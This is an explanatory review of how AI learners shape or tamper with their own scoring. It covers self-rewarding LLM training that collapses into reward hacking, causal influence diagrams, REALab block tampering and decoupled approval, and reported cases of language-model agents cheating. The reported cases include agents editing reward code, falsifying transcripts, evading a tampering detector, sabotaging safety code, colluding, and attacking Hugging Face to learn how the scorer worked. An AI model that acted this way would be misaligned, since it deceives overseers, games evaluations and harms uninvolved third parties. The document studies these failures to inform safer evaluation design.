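OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The experiment with 2% of users suggests that general tests, which are suited to finding a model that flatters most people, could miss one that flatters only a few.

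In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should count against flattery that people come to regret. But it would also reward a model for making people like flattery more over several months, just as a recommender can gain by changing its readers' tastes. A randomised trial like the one for recommenders could detect this by having users of an older and a newer model rate the same replies.

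## Language models that write and mark their own exercises

A developer can also train a language model without human ratings. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a problem several times and earns a reward for each attempt that matches a known answer. People still have to collect the problems and answers, but some developers now have the model supply one or both. The results depend heavily on who or what marks the answers.

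### Exercises that Python marks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to set programming exercises and to solve them. For each exercise, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. Python marks the answer by running the code again. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input.

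The model also earns a reward for setting a good exercise. It attempts each exercise several times, and if r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times gets 0.125. The formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the target as moderate difficulty. The model's success rate on exercises it chose is a poor measure of its ability, as is an active learner's success rate on the hard scans it queries, so the researchers tested the model on standard benchmarks.

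Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter code model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. The best competing model, trained on 57,000 human-collected problems, scored 48.6, but it started from a general model, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. Larger code models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human-collected problems.

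Learning to set exercises accounted for a small part of the improvement. The general model started at 39.8, and a version that set exercises without being trained to do so reached 45.4.

Zhao and colleagues also reported a side effect in the Llama run. In one passage of reasoning, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and argued that such systems still need oversight. The passage is alarming, but it doesn't show that the model acted on that aim.

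The model in this loop chooses what to practise, but it can't change what Python returns. The checks have small gaps. Python runs each program twice to check that the output doesn't vary, but a program that gives a different output one time in a hundred would pass 98% of the time. The model could also make its exercises look harder by failing at them, since its own attempts determine r, but it would then lose the reward for solving them, which limits what it could gain.

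### Eight answers to one question

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. In their method, *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers each test question 64 times without seeing the correct answer. The most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This is a pseudo-label, as in self-training, but the model produces a new one each time it returns to the question.

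Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives 42 five times, 36 twice and 40 once. The majority answer is 42, with a share p of 5/8. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that training fully on this label would raise the share to

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / [p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p],

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If exp(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, from 5:3 to 10:3, then 20:3, then 40:3. Real training takes only a small step towards p′ before the model votes again, so it gets there more slowly.

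| | At the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the majority | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy if 42 is correct | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy if 36 is correct | 25.0% | 4.7% |

The model's rewards are the same in both cases, so a developer who sees only the rewards can't tell whether the model is improving. He et al. prove that the model ends up certain of its initial majority answer, provided that answer stays the majority and every training step increases its share. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. For 22 of the 25, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

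*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win the vote in a small sample. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote of eight samples picks the wrong answer 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. A vote of 64 does so only about 5% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote of 64 picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time.

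### Why voting helps at first

Zuo and colleagues got good early results, raising the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The model's average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, the models' individual answers were often more accurate than their initial majority votes had been, which could not have happened if they had only learned to repeat those votes.

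The improvement on AIME is surprising because only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 36 and the model answers 42 twice, 36 once, and five other numbers once each. The label, 42, is wrong, but the five other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so five of the eight rewards are correct. If the model had given 42 five times, 36 twice and 40 once, only the reward for 40 would be correct.

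This can't be the whole explanation, because on a question with a wrong label, every positive reward still goes to a wrong answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) instead examines whether reward errors across a whole batch of questions push the model in a common direction. Training may also teach habits that help with any question. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems where the initial majority answer was nearly always wrong still improved on other tests. In another of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model's answers became 44–73% shorter. Answers had a length limit, so some of the model's gain may have come from finishing answers it would previously have left incomplete.

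For requests with no single right answer, a model can judge its own replies instead of counting votes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own replies, then trained it to prefer the ones it had scored highly. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging, and it overtook an early version of GPT-4 on one leaderboard. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods do poorly in mathematics.

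*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a reply's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model, so the reward changes whenever the model does. If one reply is twice as likely as another, and each round of training adds the difference in reward to their log odds, the odds go from 2:1 to 4:1 after one round and 16:1 after two. Three rounds are too few to show whether the real judge would keep improving, because models trained on their own votes also do well at first.

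### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its 32 answers to each problem. On two collections of problems, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, the two models performed similarly at first, but the self-rewarded model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400–600 training steps and then collapsed.

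As accuracy fell, the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. That earns a perfect score because identical answers always agree. Training on the easier MATH collection led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the problems.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a smaller model with five different rewards, including majority voting. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added word, so the model's answers became too short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

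Collapse also depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained every model for 600 steps but varied how many problems it saw. Training on 128 or fewer remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had suggested that when there are only a few problems, the model's repeated answers to each one soon agree and training stops changing it, whereas a large collection keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ.

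Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and zᵢ measures how strongly the learner prefers one of them on problem i. Some of the learner's parameters affect only that problem, while others affect all the problems, as a general preference for one answer would. On average, zᵢ changes at the rate

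(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all problems),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the shared influence and F is the push from the vote. With three answers per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer, so the push always favours whichever answer is ahead.

The first term pushes each problem toward its own majority answer. It gets weaker as N grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term pushes all the problems in the same direction, and it does not weaken as N grows. When the problems are split evenly between the two answers, the pushes cancel, but a small chance imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. A larger collection takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to flip the problems that lean the other way.

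In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism at that scale. But Ding's predictions of which runs would collapse, based on measurements of the untrained network, were no better than always predicting collapse.

### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in several ways. They could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO. Training on the easiest third of the problems also kept the model stable for three passes. They could pick these problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, without knowing the correct answers. In another run, the original model voted once on every problem, and its labels then stayed fixed. Training was much more stable,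 and the model did about as well as one that kept updating its labels.

Several remedies from 2026 try to correct the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the labels became less accurate before the model's performance fell, and that excluding the wrong ones stabilised training. It proposes obtaining correct answers for some of the problems, which reintroduces active learning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the answers with a tool, so that a wrong answer can lose the vote even when it is the most common.

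*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) changes the update instead. It attributes the collapse to a shortcut in which the model learns to produce the popular answer directly, without improving the reasoning behind it. Its method therefore updates the model only on the reasoning, excluding the words of the final answer. When the model trained on test questions, the method prevented collapse and scored 4.24 points higher than ordinary majority voting.

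Exploration can also help, but only to a limited extent. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) added a bonus for rare answers. On 500 mathematics problems, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but single answers were less accurate than without the bonus. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike can't change their ranking. In the example with eight answers, it could keep 36 from disappearing but not move it ahead of 42.

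He and colleagues had the model check each answer instead of voting. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200 and then recovered, while the model's true success rate kept rising. They classify this reward as external, but the model still did the checking, so the marking was less independent than Python's. The result may not carry over to tasks where checking is as hard as solving.

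### Shaping or drift

The model can end up with the wrong answer in two ways, and only the second could be evaluator shaping. In the first, the model learns to match a label that was wrong from the start and has not changed, such as 42 when the answer is 36. In the second, the model begins to give the same answer to every question, the labels change as well, and that change raises its score.

Shafayat and colleagues call this second failure reward hacking. The model earns the highest reward by always giving the same answer, so enough training should lead it to do so, especially if the problems are hard. On this reading, the collapse is evaluator shaping, because the model has found a standard that is easier to meet.

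The other reading is that the labels only drift. Each update moves the model towards the current labels without accounting for how this will change the next ones. Hwang and Hwang represent training this way, holding the reward fixed while they calculate each update. Ding's model also produces a collapse without any update that optimizes for easier labels. A lender's ordinary retraining likewise changes its data without being designed to.

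It is impossible to tell the readings apart by watching a single question. Take a simple version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another answer agrees with it. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i and let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two answers agree. If the reward stays fixed during the update, the push on answer i is

pᵢ(pᵢ − S).

If the update also includes its effect on the standard, it follows the slope of S, and the push is 2pᵢ(pᵢ − S). The model moves in the same direction in both cases, but twice as fast in the second. With the eight answers above, S is 0.47, so both versions make 42 more likely and 36 and 40 less likely.

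The run with fixed labels does not settle the question either. Fixed labels can't drift, and the model can't shape them, so both readings predict more stable training.

A better experiment would let the labels keep changing but stop each model from benefiting from its own effect on them. Researchers could train 100 copies of the same model on the same problems and mark each copy's answers by another copy's votes, with new pairings every round. Krueger and colleagues used a similar swap to hide the incentive for a learner to change its own inputs. If the collapse is only drift, it should happen at about the same speed, because the copies start out alike and pull each other in the same direction. If it depends on each model benefiting from labels it has made easier, swapping should largely prevent it, because those labels would go to another copy. Researchers would also have to check that the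 copies weren't drifting towards different answers, since that would slow the collapse whichever explanation is correct.

Drift seems the more likely explanation for the collapses so far, because the standard update accounts for them. But a developer can turn drift into selection for easier labels. Suppose a developer has no correct answers to check against, trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that agrees with itself most. One version scores 75% on agreement and solves half the problems, while another has collapsed and scores 100%. The developer will keep the collapsed one, even if no version's training gave it any credit for changing its labels.

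A model that writes its own questions can also influence its score through them. R-Zero rewards one model most for questions on which a second model is about 50% confident, and trains the second model on its own majority votes. A question vague enough to split the votes could earn the full reward without having a correct answer. In Absolute Zero, Python would reject such a question unless it came with a program that gave a definite output.

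Researchers, including Jang and colleagues in April 2026, have also studied models that alter their exploration to influence their own training.

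## Agents that can reach the program that scores them

The model in Absolute Zero could not change how Python marked its exercises. An agent working on a real computer may be able to change how its work is scored. Developers now give language models files to edit, commands to run and hours or days to work, and the scoring program may be on the same machine or on one that the agent can reach.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a sorting program. A grader runs the new version on ten lists, checks that each comes back in order, and times the runs. The agent might learn about the task by reading about sorting methods. It might learn about the grader by reading the grader's code to find out which lists it uses. Or it might change the grader by editing that code so that every program passes. This edit is tampering because it interferes directly with the code that supplies the score.

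Reading the grader's code is harder to judge, because it depends on what the agent does next. If the agent finds that the lists are all very long, it may choose a method that suits long lists, which the company may welcome. It may also store the ten sorted lists and return them. The grader would then give full marks to a program that doesn't sort, even though the grader works exactly as the company wrote it.

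### A drawing with five boxes

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of causes and effects in which one box is the agent's decision and another is its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such drawings to work out what an agent could gain by seeing or influencing each part of its surroundings. Suppose the company ran the old sorting program through the grader before the agent started, which produced a practice score. The drawing then has these arrows:

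- original grader → practice score
- original grader → grader at marking time → final score
- agent's decision → final score
- agent's decision → grader at marking time

The agent's decision includes both the program it writes and anything it does to the grader. The last arrow belongs in the diagram only if the agent can alter the grader.

A box has *value of information* if the agent could expect a higher final score by seeing its contents before deciding. Everitt and colleagues give a test that needs only the drawing. Add an arrow from the box X to the decision D. The drawing then allows X to have value of information unless

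X ⊥ U | D, O,

where U is the final score, O is everything else the agent observes, and ⊥ means that every path between X and U is blocked. D or anything in O blocks a path if it lies on the path as a link in a chain of causes or as a common cause. Two arrows that meet at a box also block a path, unless that box or something it affects is among D and O.

By this test, the original grader can have value of information, because a path runs from it through the grader at marking time to the final score, and the agent observes nothing on that path. The practice score can too, because the original grader affects both scores. But once the agent has read the original grader's code, the original grader is in O and blocks the path between the two scores, so the practice score no longer has value of information.

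A box has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent's choice makes a difference to the final score by way of that box. The drawing allows one if a chain of arrows runs from D to X and on to U. The formal definition compares two expected scores. Let U(X_d) be the final score if X were as it would have been under some decision d, while everything else stayed the same. There is an incentive if, for every best policy,

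E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Suppose the agent's program sorts six of the ten lists correctly, and the agent's best policy is to rewrite the grader so that the program scores ten out of ten. If the program were the same but the grader had not been rewritten, the score would be six. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the grader at marking time.

The agent has no such incentive on the practice score or the original grader, because no arrows lead to them from its decision. It might well have gained from writing the original grader itself, but it can't do so now. If the company marks the program on a separate machine, the last arrow disappears, and so does the incentive to control the grader. The original grader's code is still worth reading. An agent can therefore have good reason to look at a score, or at the rules behind it, without being able to gain by altering either.

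A chain of arrows always leads from the decision to the final score, since writing a better program also raises the score. The designer therefore has to ask which boxes the influence passes through, not only whether the agent controls its score.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same test to a recommender whose posts change a user's opinions and therefore what the user clicks. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't affect the reward. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. If it learns from users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, those changes will affect the reward again.

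The tests can rule out an incentive, because without a path in the diagram no choice of numbers can create one, but a path shows only that some choice of numbers would. The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and it handles one decision at a time. The tests also need a correct diagram, which is hard to draw when an agent's actions create new connections. An agent with no incentive to control the grader may still break it by accident.

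### Rewards stored in blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated world in which learners can reach their own rewards. REALab stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the learner can push, carry or throw. In most simulators, the reward travels to the learner through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can touch.

Suppose one block, the base, stands at 0. To deliver a reward of 1, the simulator places the other block at 1. If the learner carries that block to 30, it reads a reward of 30 until the simulator delivers the next reward and puts the block back. If the learner instead drags the base to −30, every later reward reads 30 too high, so a reward of 1 reads as 31, because the simulator still positions the other block relative to 0.

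The simulator also calculates the true reward, which the researchers use only to evaluate the learner. Like a fixed test population, it shows whether a learner with a rising score is getting better at the task. In the main task, each small apple is worth 1 and the large apple is worth 10. The large apple is in a locked room, which opens when the learner stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the learner does best by collecting the small ones first.

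Kumar and colleagues describe three learners. The ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples. A learner that received *value advice*, a rating of how good each possible action would be in the long run, collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked it up. An imitation learner, which copied a demonstrator's actions, collected apples and left the blocks alone.

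The evidence about imitation is weaker than it looks. In principle, an imitation learner could also gain by tampering, by jamming the blocks in one position so that the demonstrator always appeared to take the same easily copied action. But *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, which reports the experiments in detail, gives figures only for imitation learners whose demonstrations did not pass through the blocks. Those whose demonstrations did pass through the blocks performed significantly worse, apparently because of how the blocks worked.

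Tampering is also hard to tell from accidental contact, since any learner may bump into a block on the way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to separate the two, so they recommend comparing each learner with one that has nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

The designers of decoupled approval wanted a learner that would leave its feedback alone even if it could reach it and nobody was checking. A supervisor gives approval, which rates an action by its long-term consequences, so the learner only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. One step of training works like this:

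1. The agent looks at its situation and draws an action to carry out.
2. It draws a second action, the query, from the same probabilities but independently of the first.
3. It carries out the first action, and the supervisor rates the query.
4. The agent reads the rating, which the first action may have corrupted, and makes the query more or less likely in future according to that rating.

Suppose the agent has two actions, working and tampering, and picks each half the time. Working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering also adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads next. With ordinary feedback on the action it has just taken, the agent reads 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, when the agent asks about working, it reads 1 if it worked and 11 if it tampered, for an average of 6. When it asks about tampering,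 it reads 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The average for working is higher by 1, the same difference as if the agent couldn't tamper with the ratings.

The general proof uses the same independence. Let δ be the true approval of the query k, let c be the amount that the executed action adds, and let g(k) be the direction in which the agent's parameters must move to make k more likely. The average update is

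E[(δ + c) g(k)] = E[δ g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The corruption therefore drops out on average, however large it is. But in the example, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering in a quarter of its steps, and each of those steps makes tampering more likely.

The researchers also adapted Q-learning, which needs an extra correction because it updates its estimate for an action only when it queries that action. They weight each update by the inverse of the query's probability, just as an active learner weights the cases it chooses. Without the weights, the method can settle on tampering.

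They tested these learners in the room with the apples. In place of the supervisor, they used a neural network trained on the true rewards, without adding a penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
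| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning, no weights) | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last learner had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidents. One version of decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval one step at a time, which gave the agent no reason to travel towards a block to tamper with it later. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but for the approval learners the runs differed by less than 3 percentage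 points.

The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode. It ended 98% of episodes when applied to an agent that had learned without it. An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to move the blocks in ways it missed, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. A developer who watched only the detector's output might have thought the problem was solved.

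The theory makes the strong assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers in half of its steps, queries about tampering get an average rating of 5 and queries about working still get 1, so training makes tampering more common. But if the agent tampers in fewer than one step in ten, the average rating for tampering is below 1 and training makes it rarer. The researchers suspect that their method often works outside its assumptions for this kind of reason, but they have not proved it.

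They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Accurate approval is harder to give than in ordinary training, because the supervisor has to rate actions whose results nobody will see. The proofs give little information about how a trained network will behave in situations that did not occur in training. The experiments used about 100 million steps per agent, far more than a human supervisor could rate.

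Under decoupled approval, the agent can still influence its feedback. The two decoupled versions of Q-learning receive exactly the same feedback and differ only in their weights, yet one provably learns the right behaviour and the other may settle on tampering. A designer could not predict this difference from a diagram of the feedback alone, and so has to examine the training method as well.

### Language models that cheat on their tests

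Early evidence of reward tampering by language models came from an artificial experiment. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials.

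Cheating soon turned up in models that nobody had trained this way. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, compared with under 1% on a broader set. The model could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks, which fits the idea that knowing how a grader works makes cheating easier, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

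Later in 2025, Anthropic found that learning to cheat could lead to other misbehavior. A model that had learned to cheat on coding exercises also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the effect depends on how the model interprets cheating as well as on the cheating itself.

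Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

The way an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes, so its time horizon could be below, at or above 20 hours. Counting the cheats as successes rewards the model for beating the grader, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved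 some of those tasks honestly.

### What the Hugging Face agents were looking for

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. An agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent can't score on these tasks by honest work, so even a small chance of fooling the grader gives it a better expected score.

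OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

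*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents could produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that the scorer would also check a transcript of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get around that check.

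METR describes projects that involved all three acts:

| What the agents sought or changed | Kind of act | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions to their tasks | Learning about the task | Dominated the first hours, then gave way to cheating |
| How the scorer worked | Learning about the grader | Learned the start of the command that ran it |
| Easier versions of the software under test | Changing the grader | Built many, but METR never saw them replace the originals |
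| Transcripts of their own work | Changing the grader | Falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, in small trials |
| The scoring process itself | Changing the grader | Found no general way to fool it |

Falsifying a transcript is the same kind of behavior as changing the grader, because the agents expected the transcript to determine their score. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering transcripts, and it thinks the true figure is likely higher.

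OpenAI had not actually included the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the agents pursued an incentive that was not present. A causal influence diagram of the actual test would have had no arrow from the transcript to the score, and so no incentive to control the transcript. The agents acted as if that arrow existed, based on the benchmark's paper.

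METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. The agents hoped to find its source code or records of other runs. METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning during the hour when most of them joined. The labels could overlap:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's source code, information about it, or direct access to it | 97 |
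| A solution, or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the analysis labeled about 60 as trying to understand the scorer or obtain its source code, and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The largest category also combines reading the scorer's code with gaining access to the scorer, so we can't tell from the 97 how many agents were trying only to learn about the scorer and how many were trying to change it.

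Other parts of the record show that the agents wanted information about the scorer so they could make a false solution pass. Many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so the information could not have helped them find a legitimate solution. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software under test, which would have let the agents replace that software with an easier version.

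Some of the agents' work fits the definition of exploration. To find out how the scorer behaved, an agent had to finish its own task and leave behind a small program that would report what happened next. The program might malfunction and cause the agent to fail, and the agent would no longer be running when the report arrived. Agents with little time left volunteered for these experiments or gave in to pressure from others. One with a lot of time left was persuaded to stop early, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

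These agents were learning how to get a score they had not earned, whereas a lender that approves a doubtful applicant learns whether that person can repay. Exploration can therefore be part of evaluator shaping, and the fact that it gathers information doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

The harm to other people also matters. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to anything, so the attack would have been wrong even if every agent had wanted only to read about the scorer and had gone back to honest work afterwards.

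The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided some of the more destructive actions. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack.

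METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from METR's report. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour or check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but could not rule it out. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted.

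A developer might try to remove the motive for such searches by telling agents exactly how their work will be scored. This would help an agent that is unsure what the task requires. But in this case the agents already had the flags, and they would have learned that nobody was checking their transcripts. Every one of them could have received full marks for a task it had not done, without attacking Hugging Face. Before publishing its scoring rules, a developer has to make sure that knowing them doesn't make cheating easy. It also has to remove impossible tasks, or give credit to an agent that correctly reports that its task can't be done.
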